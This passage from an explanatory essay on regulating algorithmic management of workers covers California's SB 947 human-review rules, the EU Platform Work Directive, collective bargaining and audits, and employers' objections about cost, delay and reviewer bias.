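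If a law covers only decisions made solely by software, an employer can argue that a supervisor made them. In 2019 the researcher Ben Wagner called rubber-stamping by humans "quasi-automation", according to SmarterArticles, and warned that it can take decisions outside the rules for automated ones. European courts have partly closed this gap. The Amsterdam court treated Uber's token human involvement as no involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But someone still has to bring a case and show how little the supervisor did.

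California's "primarily" rule should cover her more easily, because the software picked the names. Her employer would then have to direct someone to corroborate each one, but the law allows the reviewer to use the same data that produced the output. Suppose one of the forty is the picker who stood at the jammed belt. The supervisor opens the scanner log, sees a twelve-minute gap and confirms that the software measured it correctly. That counts as corroboration, even though she has learned nothing new. If she had checked the maintenance log, she would have learned that the output was misleading, and her employer could not then have used it, but the law doesn't require her to check it.

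An employer could also dispute that it relied primarily on the software. Suppose a firm dismisses the workers with the lowest total scores, and the total is 40 percent the software's score and 60 percent the supervisor's rating. If the supervisor gives everyone either 70 or 75 out of 100, her ratings can change a worker's total by only 3 points. If the software's scores range from 20 to 95, they can change it by 30. The software's scores would then almost entirely determine who is dismissed, but a court that looked only at the percentages would miss this.

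The Platform Work Directive largely avoids the problem, because its rights to an explanation and a review apply whether the software took a decision or only supported it. It would not help this supervisor's staff, because a warehouse with ordinary employees isn't a platform. The directive also doesn't define when a person has "taken" a decision, so courts will have to settle whether 90 seconds and a signature are enough.

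### Individual appeals and collective means

Few couriers will use these individual rights over a $4 underpayment, but a union could find the error and contest it once for everyone it affected.

The directive lets workers' representatives get detailed information about the systems, including the main factors behind decisions and their relative importance, before the platform introduces a system and whenever they ask. A worker can have her data sent directly to a third party, such as a union. If 300 couriers did this, the union could compare their recorded waiting times with their pay and find the fault within days. Representatives can also request a review or join court proceedings on workers' behalf. Platforms must provide, and may not monitor, a private channel through which workers can contact each other and their representatives, even if they have never met.

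A platform must consult workers' representatives before it introduces or substantially changes a system, and if it has more than 250 workers in a country, it must also pay for an expert to assist them. But this right to consultation covers only employees. Representatives of self-employed couriers get much of the information but don't have to be consulted, so disputes over employment status also affect which workers have a say in the software.

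An employer that only has to consult workers still makes the decision, but works councils in Germany have more power. An employer there needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if they can't agree. A council can therefore make its consent conditional on, for example, linking the belt's log to the scanners.

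Bargaining can also change decisions that are not errors. A picker can appeal against being marked idle for twelve minutes, but no reviewer will lower a target of 200 items an hour just because she finds it exhausting. A union can negotiate a target of 180, or one that allows time for helping newcomers. SB 947 lets a union and an employer opt out of the law if their agreement explicitly waives it and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. A strong union could get more than the law offers, but a weak one might accept vague promises in exchange for a pay rise.

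Among these methods, only audits could find errors nobody suspects. The directive requires platforms to evaluate how individual decisions affect workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. The evaluation could include a random sample of cases that nobody appealed, but the directive doesn't specify the method. Platforms also carry out the evaluations themselves. If they do so only every two years, a fault that wrongly suspends 50 people a month could affect 1,200 before the next evaluation.

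Collective measures can't entirely replace individual appeals. A union knows no better than the platform where a particular courier's customers live, and it may neglect workers whose interests differ from those of most members. Fast pickers, for example, might vote for a bonus scheme that gets slower ones dismissed. Appeals provide the facts of particular cases, and unions and auditors can use a few such cases to get a correction for everyone.

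### Employers' objections

Employers' first objection is the cost. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer who represents employers, complained about "10 hoops you have to jump through per tool", as quoted by SmarterArticles. These laws require a human decision only for the most serious cases, not for every assignment and pay calculation, which would be very expensive to review. Foodinho's figures give a rough idea of the cost. It made about 60,000 deactivations and blocks in 2022. Reviewing them all at 20 minutes each would take about 20,000 hours a year, the work of 12 or 13 full-time staff. If each employee cost €40,000 a year, the total would be about €500,000, or €14 per active courier. Many of the blocks were routine, so the real cost could be lower.

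The objection about delay is stronger. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver has threatened her, the platform should suspend him at once. The directive requires a human decision for any restriction or suspension, with no explicit exception for emergencies. A large platform can keep someone on duty all night to approve urgent suspensions in a minute, then investigate properly the next day. A small platform may struggle to staff the night. Lawmakers could allow a short automatic hold for serious safety reports, as long as a person reviewed it within hours and the platform paid the worker for lost time if the report proved false. Without a strict time limit, though, platforms could label ordinary fraud flags as emergencies.

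Employers can also argue that people are biased and often make a good system worse. The experiments partly support this, since the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study overruled more correct recommendations than wrong ones. But under SB 947, a reviewer who disagrees with the software can only stop the employer from using its output against someone. A biased reviewer could unfairly spare her friends but couldn't use the review to punish a person the software never flagged. Firms can also audit the reviewers. If a reviewer blocks 30 percent of proposed dismissals for one ethnic group and 10 percent for another, and the cases are otherwise similar, the firm has found a bias it can correct.

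The rules overlap. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers, describes SB 947 as an extra layer on existing regulations. Employers that follow SB 947's notice rules don't have to give substantially similar notices under other state laws, although rules from California's privacy agency still apply. In Europe, a platform that suspends a courier because of an AI score may have duties under the GDPR, the AI Act and the directive at once. The AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, so a single good explanation should often be enough. Employers would have a better case for merging the rules than for dropping them, because a single set of rules could also cover the warehouse staff whom the directive leaves out.
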